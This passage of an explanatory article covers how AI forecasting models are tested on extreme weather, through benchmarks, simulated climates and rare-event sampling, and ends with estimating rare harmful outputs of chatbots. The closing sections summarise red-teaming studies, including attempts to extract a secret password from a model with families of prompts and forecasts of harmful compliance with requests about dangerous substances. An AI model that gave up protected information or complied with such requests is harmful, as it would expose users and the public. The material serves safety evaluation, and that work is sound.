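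The AI forecasts would score better on average error here. Suppose the temperature in a town suddenly falls by 22 K at noon. One forecast predicts the full sudden drop three hours late, so it is wrong by 22 K for three hours. Another spreads the drop evenly from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., so its error never exceeds 11 K. Over the whole day, the RMSE is 7.8 K for the sharp forecast and 3.2 K for the gradual one. The gradual forecast is better for deciding when to bring cattle in, but only the sharp one shows that wet roads could freeze within minutes.

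Some of the missing sharpness is unavoidable at this resolution. A model that produces a forecast every six hours can't show a drop that takes less than an hour, and a grid box 28 km wide averages the air on both sides of the front. A finer grid and shorter steps might therefore sharpen the forecast even if the model learned nothing new about cold fronts.

Schumacher and colleagues speculate that the AI models got the timing right because they had learned the typical speed of fronts, which happened to be faster than the speed in the physics-based forecasts. If so, the same models should predict the arrival of unusually slow fronts too early. Testing this explanation would take a set of fronts that moved at different speeds, rather than a single case.

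### Extreme Weather Bench

Extreme Weather Bench, published in May 2026, is a free software package for running the same case studies on any forecasting model. It contains 329 cases from 2020 to 2024. The table combines the methods described by McGovern and colleagues with the case counts in Extreme Weather Bench's *Case Studies*.

| Hazard | Cases | Reference data | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
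| Heatwaves | 46 | Hourly station temperatures | Errors in the highest temperature and warmest night |
| Freezes | 14 | Hourly station temperatures | Error in the lowest temperature |
| Severe storm days | 115 | Tornado and hail reports from the US, Canada and Australia | Overlap of forecast and actual risk areas, false alarms, missed reports |
| Atmospheric rivers | 56 | ERA5 | Overlap and displacement where the river reaches land |
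| Tropical cyclones | 98 | IBTrACS, an international archive of storm tracks | Errors in the place and time of landfall, pressure and wind |

For most hazards, the benchmark also measures how many days ahead a model first predicts the event. Its temperature scores allow the predicted peak to be up to 24 hours early or late, so a model that predicts the right maximum on the wrong day avoids the double penalty.

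The researchers found candidate events in disaster databases, scientific papers, news reports and Wikipedia, so the selection still leans towards damaging events. They used ERA5 to set the events' boundaries. To count as a heatwave, an event must have at least three days with temperatures above the 85th percentile for the place and season. Many of the cases are therefore well within the range of past weather, and the benchmark doesn't score record-breaking events separately.

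It adds "marginal" cases to discourage exaggeration. For temperature, these are large areas where temperatures stayed between the 16th and 84th percentiles for at least five days. For storms, they are days in the US and Canada with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports.

The storm cases show why it is useful to include marginal days. On days with severe outbreaks, the AI models generally matched the affected areas better than HRES and had fewer false alarms. On marginal days, they generally predicted too much severe weather. The marginal temperature cases are a weaker check because they are ordinary weather, so a model that exaggerates only when the weather is already getting hot would do well on them. Cyclones and atmospheric rivers have no marginal cases.

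### Testing how variables fit together

A forecast can have small errors in temperature, wind and humidity and still combine them in a way the real atmosphere would not. *ExtremePhysBench*, published in November 2026, tests for this. One of its checks uses the fact that warm air takes up more room than cold air. The thickness in metres of the layer between the 850 and 700 hPa pressure levels is approximately

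29.3 × average temperature in kelvins × ln(850/700)

Ignoring moisture, which a full calculation would include, the layer is about 1,590 m thick at 280 K and should be about 11 m thicker at 282 K. If a model warms the layer by 2 K without making it thicker, the temperature and thickness may each look nearly right, but they are inconsistent with each other.

The benchmark has 25 such checks, or diagnostics. Ten apply to every event, five to heat and cold, five to rain and five to tropical cyclones. Other diagnostics measure how much moisture the wind brings into a region and how strongly air circulates around a storm. The researchers calculate each one from the forecast and from ERA5, and measure the difference as an RMSE, *E*. They then convert it to a score:

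score = 100 × exp[−(*E*/*S*)²]

Here *S* is a fixed tolerance for that diagnostic. An error of half the tolerance scores 78, an error equal to it scores 37, and an error of twice the tolerance scores 2. A perfect score means the forecast matches ERA5, including any small imbalances in ERA5.

The 820 events from 2022 to 2025 consist of 314 periods of extreme heat, 106 of extreme cold, 275 of heavy rain and 125 cyclones that reached land. The researchers chose them by fixed rules without looking at any forecasts. Forecasting each event at several lead times gives 6,317 tasks. The table shows the average scores. The overall score uses only the ten shared diagnostics, so it is not an average of the other columns.

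| Model | Overall | Heat | Cold | Rain | Cyclones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 46.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 34.8 | 57.8 |
| Aurora | 42.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 62.1 |
| GraphCast | 42.4 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 32.0 | 60.9 |
| Pangu-Weather | 42.1 | 55.6 | 34.9 | 31.3 | 58.4 |
| SFNO | 38.0 | 50.7 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 58.6 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 35.5 | 45.1 | 28.7 | 23.5 | 54.4 |
| GFS | 26.8 | 35.2 | 22.9 | 18.2 | 41.7 |

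All but GFS are AI models. The best model depended on the physical process as well as the hazard. In heavy rain, GraphCast matched the amount of water vapour best, but FengWu better captured how the wind moved and concentrated it. In cyclones, Aurora matched the circulation near the centre best, and GraphCast matched the warm core best.

These rankings are similar to rankings by RMSE overall (a correlation of 0.89), though less so for cyclones (0.70). The two measures can disagree much more on individual events. For Tropical Cyclone Meari in 2022, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 variables compared, but their physical scores were 38.8 and 29.3. The researchers picked this case for its contrast, so it doesn't show how often such disagreements occur.

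The low scores for GFS are weak evidence that physics-based models get the physics wrong. The AI models have an advantage because they start from ERA5, which is also the reference. Scoring GFS against its own analysis raised its overall score to 30.3, still below every AI model. Most of the diagnostics also compare maps point by point, so the double penalty applies. This may have lowered the scores of GFS and perhaps of FourCastNet 3, the only AI model in the test designed to produce ensembles. The benchmark used one member of its ensemble, which would not be smoothed like an average. For cyclones, the researchers reduced this problem by aligning the centres of the forecast and real storms, but GFS still came last.

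HRES is missing because the researchers had no continuous archive of its forecasts for the four years. The thresholds for heat, cold and rain are at the 5th or 95th percentile, so most of these events probably did not set records.

### Grid-point errors and whole features

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of air that carries large amounts of water vapour and can bring heavy rain when it reaches land. Forecasters identify one by its vapour transport, which combines humidity and wind through the depth of the atmosphere. Extreme Weather Bench requires vapour transport of at least 400 kg per metre per second over at least 500 grid points, among other conditions.

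This threshold can reverse a ranking. The invented example below shows vapour transport in five neighbouring cells across a river.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | RMSE | Overlap above 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 200 | 450 | 600 | 450 | 200 | | |
| Smooth forecast | 280 | 380 | 390 | 380 | 280 | 115 | 0% |
| Sharp forecast, one cell off | 200 | 200 | 450 | 600 | 450 | 184 | 50% |

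The smooth forecast has a much smaller error but contains no river, while the sharp forecast has one of the right size and strength in slightly the wrong place. The overlap is the number of cells above 400 in both the forecast and reality, divided by the number above 400 in at least one of them.

Messori and colleagues describe several studies with this pattern. In one, AI models had smaller errors in vapour transport and placed atmospheric rivers more accurately, but made them too small, weak and smooth. In another, HRES detected atmospheric rivers along the US West Coast better than five AI models did during the first four days of the forecast. Aurora had some of the best grid-point scores in that study but was the worst at detecting the rivers.

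McGovern and colleagues found the opposite, with the AI models' rivers overlapping the real ones better than HRES's did in almost all their comparisons. The reason for the disagreement isn't clear. Using ERA5 as the reference may have helped the AI models. But Messori and colleagues warn that many detection methods were designed for physics-based models and reanalyses such as ERA5, so they may favour physics-based forecasts.

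Tropical cyclone forecasts show a similar split between track and intensity. AI models generally predict tracks better, but in most of the studies in the review they make storms too weak. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models matched GFS on the track but, unlike GFS, underestimated the low-level winds. The result for intensity can reverse if forecasts are compared with ERA5, in which storms are also too weak, instead of with the official storm records.

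AI models do not always show this weakness. Across the landfalls in Extreme Weather Bench, they mostly predicted central pressure better than HRES in the Western Hemisphere, but predicted wind speed worse than HRES in the Eastern Hemisphere.

### The November 2026 review

Messori and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies that compared AI and physics-based forecasts of extremes. They found 646 different papers and kept 73. They conclude that, for extremes within the range of the training data, AI models mostly do better on temperature, cyclone tracks and the location of large weather systems. The evidence is mixed for heavy rain and for detecting features such as atmospheric rivers, and it favours physics-based models for the intensity of events.

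They conclude that physics-based models are still better at forecasting records. The evidence for this is limited, because only a handful of the 73 papers deal with records explicitly. The largest is the April 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, and most of the rest are case studies. In one, on the record rain in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast predicted the location and timing better than HRES but underestimated the total rainfall. Another found that an AI ensemble gave better probability forecasts than the IFS ensemble for a 2023 heatwave in northern China, though both forecast temperatures that were too low in the northeast.

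The review left preprints out of its formal evidence, so its conclusion about records doesn't take into account the autumn 2026 ensemble studies by Van Velthoven and colleagues and by Wessel and colleagues, which found AI ensembles ahead on many of the same questions. Messori and colleagues note that almost all the published tests on records used single-forecast models trained on squared error. The conclusion therefore applies mainly to those models and provides little evidence about the newer ensembles.

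The review's most consistent finding is that combining AI and physics-based models works well. During the floods in northern China in July 2023, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to three days ahead when GFS supplied the surrounding weather, and up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied it. This fits the evidence from the cold front and the cyclones, where AI models were better at predicting position and physics-based models were better at predicting intensity.

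For future tests, Messori and colleagues recommend the following:

- Report results for records separately from those for extremes within the training range.
- Start every model from the same initial state.
- Use reference data that are independent of all the models, such as station observations.
- Use proper scores, and check the whole range of forecasts and their physical consistency.
- Build a shared benchmark for extremes and records.

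Neither event benchmark meets all of these criteria yet. Extreme Weather Bench uses station data and starts its AI models from the European Centre's analyses, but it doesn't separate record-breaking events from other events and so far scores only single forecasts. ExtremePhysBench checks physical consistency in detail, but it uses ERA5 as its reference, and most of its AI models were trained on ERA5.

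## Testing events that no archive contains

An event that happens on average once in 1,000 years has about a 4% chance of appearing in a 40-year archive, and a 0.1% chance of falling in any one held-out year. Tests on held-out years and withheld-event experiments such as StormGen's both need real examples of the event. When there are none, testers can simulate the event, or estimate a system's failure rate from tests in which it had no failures.

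### A simulated climate as a complete record

A climate model is a physics-based model that researchers use to simulate decades or centuries of weather instead of days. It can supply a very long record with no gaps or measurement errors, though it doesn't reproduce the weather of real dates. A tester can train an AI model on a few decades of that record, about as much as ERA5 offers, and test it on the remaining centuries.

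*Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepX-GAN to generate 30-day sequences of daily maximum temperatures across the Middle East and North Africa. DeepX-GAN is a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One turns random noise into temperature maps, and the other learns to tell these maps from the training data. The model is designed to produce plausible summer weather, including heat beyond anything in its training data, rather than to forecast particular days.

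The simulated world was a 1,000-year run of the climate model CESM2 without human-caused warming. The researchers reserved 660 years for testing and trained DeepX-GAN six times, each time on a different random 36-year segment of the remaining years. In a stable climate, each reserved year has a 1-in-37 chance of being hotter than all 36 training years, so the 660 reserved years should include about 18 such years.

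DeepX-GAN differs from the baseline model in learning which places tend to be extremely hot together. For two places *i* and *j*, it uses

χ = probability that *i* is extreme, given that *j* is extreme

If two cities each exceed their 95th-percentile temperature on 5% of days, and both do so on the same 3% of days, χ is 0.6. If their hot days were unrelated, χ would be 0.05. The second network receives a map that reflects these links between cities, so the first network has to reproduce them for the second to classify its output as real.

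| Compared with the 660 reserved years | DeepX-GAN | Baseline model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly maximum of the regional average temperature | Similar up to return periods of several centuries | Increasingly too hot beyond 120 years |
| Largest connected hot areas | Within the simulated range | Larger than any in the simulation |
| Links between extremes in different places | Closer match | Poorer match |

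A value with a return period of 120 years is exceeded once in 120 years on average. Liu and colleagues also fitted a standard statistical curve for extremes to the 36 training years, but its estimates for long return periods varied too much with the choice of segment to be of much use.

The results are good evidence that a generative model can go moderately beyond its training record. The evidence is weaker for the rarest events, because 660 years contain only about five events rarer than one in 120 years and about two rarer than one in 300. Repeating the training six times doesn't help, since every version was tested on the same reserved years. The simulated climate was also stable, so the test doesn't show how well the model would work in a warming climate.

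Simulations can supply a different climate too. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test* (2026) tested an AI ocean model on a simulation of conditions 6,000 years ago. The model reproduced the large-scale patterns and seasonal changes but was weaker on interactions deep in the ocean. As training continued, a lower average squared error did not guarantee better results on the ancient climate. The researchers chose this period because it mostly rearranges familiar conditions, so it tests new combinations more than new extremes.

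### Restarting a simulation just before an extreme

Even a 1,000-year simulation contains only about one 1,000-year event. Ensemble boosting produces more examples by restarting the model shortly before the peak of a simulated extreme, with tiny changes to the starting conditions. Because the system is chaotic, these changes grow into different versions of the event.

*A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (Effenberger, Roemer and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of boosted heatwaves around Paris. An earlier team had picked three severe heatwaves from CESM2 simulations of 2005–2035. They restarted each one on 12 different days, 4 to 15 days before its peak, and ran the model 100 times from each day, changing the humidity by no more than a rounding error. This gave 3 × 12 × 100 = 3,600 simulated heatwaves.

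A tester could start an AI model from the same states and compare its forecasts with the simulated outcomes. The comparison should include every run, because keeping only the hottest runs would again favor models that exaggerate. The AI model would also need training on CESM2 output, or differences between CESM2's climate and ERA5's would count as forecast errors.

The 3,600 runs don't show how likely such heat is, because all of them are based on three heatwaves that the researchers chose for their severity. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (Finkel, 2024) explains that boosting in general produces plausible examples but not their probabilities.

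Researchers have since tried to estimate how likely such extremes are. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (2025) combines restarted runs from many original events to estimate how quickly probability falls beyond a high threshold. If the restart is too late, the new runs barely differ from the original, and if it is too early, most of them lose the extreme. In *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, Finkel and O'Gorman (2025) used well-timed restarts to estimate the probabilities of extreme rain and heat faster than with ordinary simulation, though in a model of a planet covered by ocean.

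### Steering simulations towards rare events

Rare-event sampling is designed to produce examples of rare events and estimate their probabilities. The researcher starts many simulations, pauses them at intervals, copies the ones that seem to be heading for an extreme, and drops some of the others. Each run has a weight that corrects for the copying.

Take 400 runs, of which 40 look promising. The algorithm makes four copies of each promising run, and each copy counts as a quarter of a run. It thins the other 360 runs to 240, which count as 1.5 runs each, so there are still 400 in total. If 32 of the copies and two of the other runs end in a heatwave, the estimated probability is

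(32 × 0.25 + 2 × 1.5) / 400 = 2.75%

It is hard to tell which runs are promising. Choosing runs that are already hot works for unusually hot seasons but fails for a week-long heatwave, because a run's current temperature is a poor guide to its temperature weeks later. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) chose runs with an AI weather model instead. They trained it on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, and had it make 100 forecasts for each run at each pause. Runs with a higher average forecast temperature for the target week in early August were more likely to be copied.

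PlaSim is fast enough that the researchers could check the answer with 50,000 ordinary simulations. The table shows the results for seven-day heatwaves over France and the US Midwest.

| Method | Number of runs | Estimated return periods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 400 | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| Sampling guided by current temperature | 400 | Too few severe heatwaves beyond about 100 years |
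| Sampling guided by AI forecasts | 400 | Accurate up to the 50,000-year limit of the check |
| Statistical curve | 400 | Range includes the right answer but is up to four times as wide |
| AI model alone | 50,000 | Wrong even at about ten years |

For 10,000-year heatwaves, the AI-guided method was generally more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation. But for the precision of the probabilities for France, the gain peaked at 25 times and fell to ten times for the rarest events.

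The last row is a direct test of an AI model in a fully known world. On its own, the AI model got both the average and the variability of the heat index wrong, but its forecasts were accurate enough to identify the runs heading for a heatwave. Accurate forecasts a few weeks ahead therefore don't guarantee that a long simulation will have the right frequency of extremes. Lancelin and colleagues note that their AI model left out soil moisture, which strongly affects summer heat.

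Other AI models do better in long runs. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (Kwa, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten years of the emulator's output resembled the physics-based reference up to the 99.9999th percentile, a level that one value in a million exceeds. The emulator would have to save a value every five minutes to produce a million values for one place in ten years, so the percentile probably pools many places. If so, it is weak evidence that the emulator gets very rare events right at any one of them.

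Researchers are also using rare-event sampling inside AI climate models. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) shows why this is needed even when a model takes little compute to run. For the most extreme hot and dry event in the study, only two of 16 attempts at plain random sampling produced even one example. *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, a conference abstract, proposes using AI-guided sampling to generate extremes that are missing from the training data. Developers would have to keep some of these generated events out of training, because an event used in training can no longer serve as a test.

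### The simulator's own errors

A test inside a simulation is only as reliable as the simulator. If CESM2 makes heatwaves too short, an AI model can perfectly match the simulated centuries reserved for testing and still be wrong about real heatwaves. Lancelin and colleagues state that they did not examine how well PlaSim's rare events represent the real world.

AI models also inherit such errors from their training data. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Gan Zhang, 2026) compared three versions of ACE2, an AI climate model, with the data each was trained on. The versions trained on a physics-based model's output reproduced that model's regional errors in extreme temperatures and its excess of hot days. The version trained on ERA5 matched ERA5's hot days.

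*Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) also used the ERA5 version of ACE2. The model was run from 12 starting states, each through 40 repetitions of conditions from 2001–2022, for a total of 10,560 simulated years. Each run took about 36 hours on one chip. No archive is long enough to check the rarest events in such a dataset, and matching the number of hot days is only weak evidence that those events are realistic. Zhang also found that summer land temperatures in ACE2 soon stop influencing later ones, which could particularly affect its simulation of long heatwaves.

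Testers can repeat the test with several climate models, although these may share some errors. *Solving the lack of data issue for machine learning* (Lancelin, Bouchet and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining simulations with historical observations to estimate the probabilities of very rare events. The observations can correct a simulator's errors in everyday conditions, but they contain little information about events that have never happened.

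### What a test without failures can show

Many AI systems have no equivalent of a climate model. The developer of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may test it on thousands of requests and get no dangerous answers. The failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on that rate.

If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

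(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A test of 1,000 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. For a weather model tested twice a day at one place, that would take about 4,100 years. Even a system ten times safer than required, with a true failure rate of one in ten million, would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in those three million trials. After one failure, the tester would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure, to show that the rate is below one in a million.

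The rule also requires trials that are independent and drawn from the conditions of real use. A thousand rewordings of ten requests may provide little more evidence than ten trials. Likewise, if a year's weather records came from 200 separate events, a perfect result would only put the failure rate per event below about 1.5%, however many grid cells the events covered.

The rule of three's upper bound can be far above the true failure rate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use would include about 100. If the test found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 30,000 failures in real use.

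### Extrapolating from a small test

Counting failures wastes information because it ignores how close a language model came to failing. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely reply, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each.

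Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples by using the same principle as rare-event sampling. They drew replies from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then reweighted the results to match the original model.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast the worst case among far more requests than they test. For each test request, they measure the probability *p* of a harmful output and convert it to a score:

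ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. In that case, if *S*(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, its logarithm falls along a straight line at high scores:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

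They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The score that one request in *n* exceeds is the point where *S* = 1/*n*:

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Between these two groups, the minimum chance *p* rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so its exponent shrinks by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in requests.

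| Riskiest request in | Chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 others.

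The average error was much larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The 28% of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so such misses can be small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

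None of these forecasts extrapolated to more than about 1,000 times as many requests as the test used. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but this is hard to check because doing so would take billions of requests.

### When the extrapolation fails

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that a dataset marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the true worst case for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest risk among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60, even though it was extrapolated to only about eight times as many prompts.

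The forecast can be wrong for several reasons. Chance variation in the few highest test scores tends to make it too high. If the true tail curves away from the straight line used for the forecast, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous error comes from missing a rare kind of input during testing, because this always makes the forecast too low.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of them (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), while a million prompts in real use would contain about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts. A line fitted to those scores would not reveal the trick, even if it fit perfectly, and neither would a more sophisticated curve.

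In this example, the test and real use draw on the same mix of prompts, and the test is too small. If the mix changes, a larger test may not help. Schwarzer and Niekum instructed a model never to reveal a password and tried to extract it with several families of prompts. When the test contained only the mildest family and real use contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases if real use is large enough, so it is not enough to check that test prompts resemble real ones on average.

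Estimates of extreme weather have failed in a similar way. Liu and colleagues note that the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave exceeded upper limits that statisticians had estimated from earlier, shorter records.

Angell and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2026. Their estimates for a set of test requests could accurately predict both the average and the worst-case harm for unseen requests. But they also found that harmless-looking rewordings could change a request's risk by several powers of ten, so the result may not hold for users who phrase their requests differently.

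Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst cases fall close to the line, instead of changing the forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs safeguards. In the password experiment, training without them made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

Developers can also search directly for inputs that cause failures. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), such searches find extreme failures but don't measure how likely they are in ordinary use. The paper's method estimates that probability for a specified mix of prompts, so developers still have to choose a mix that represents ordinary use.

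Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the riskiest requests after release and updating the forecast as real requests arrive. This would reduce the mismatch between testing and actual use, but the forecast would include a new kind of input only after someone had tried it.
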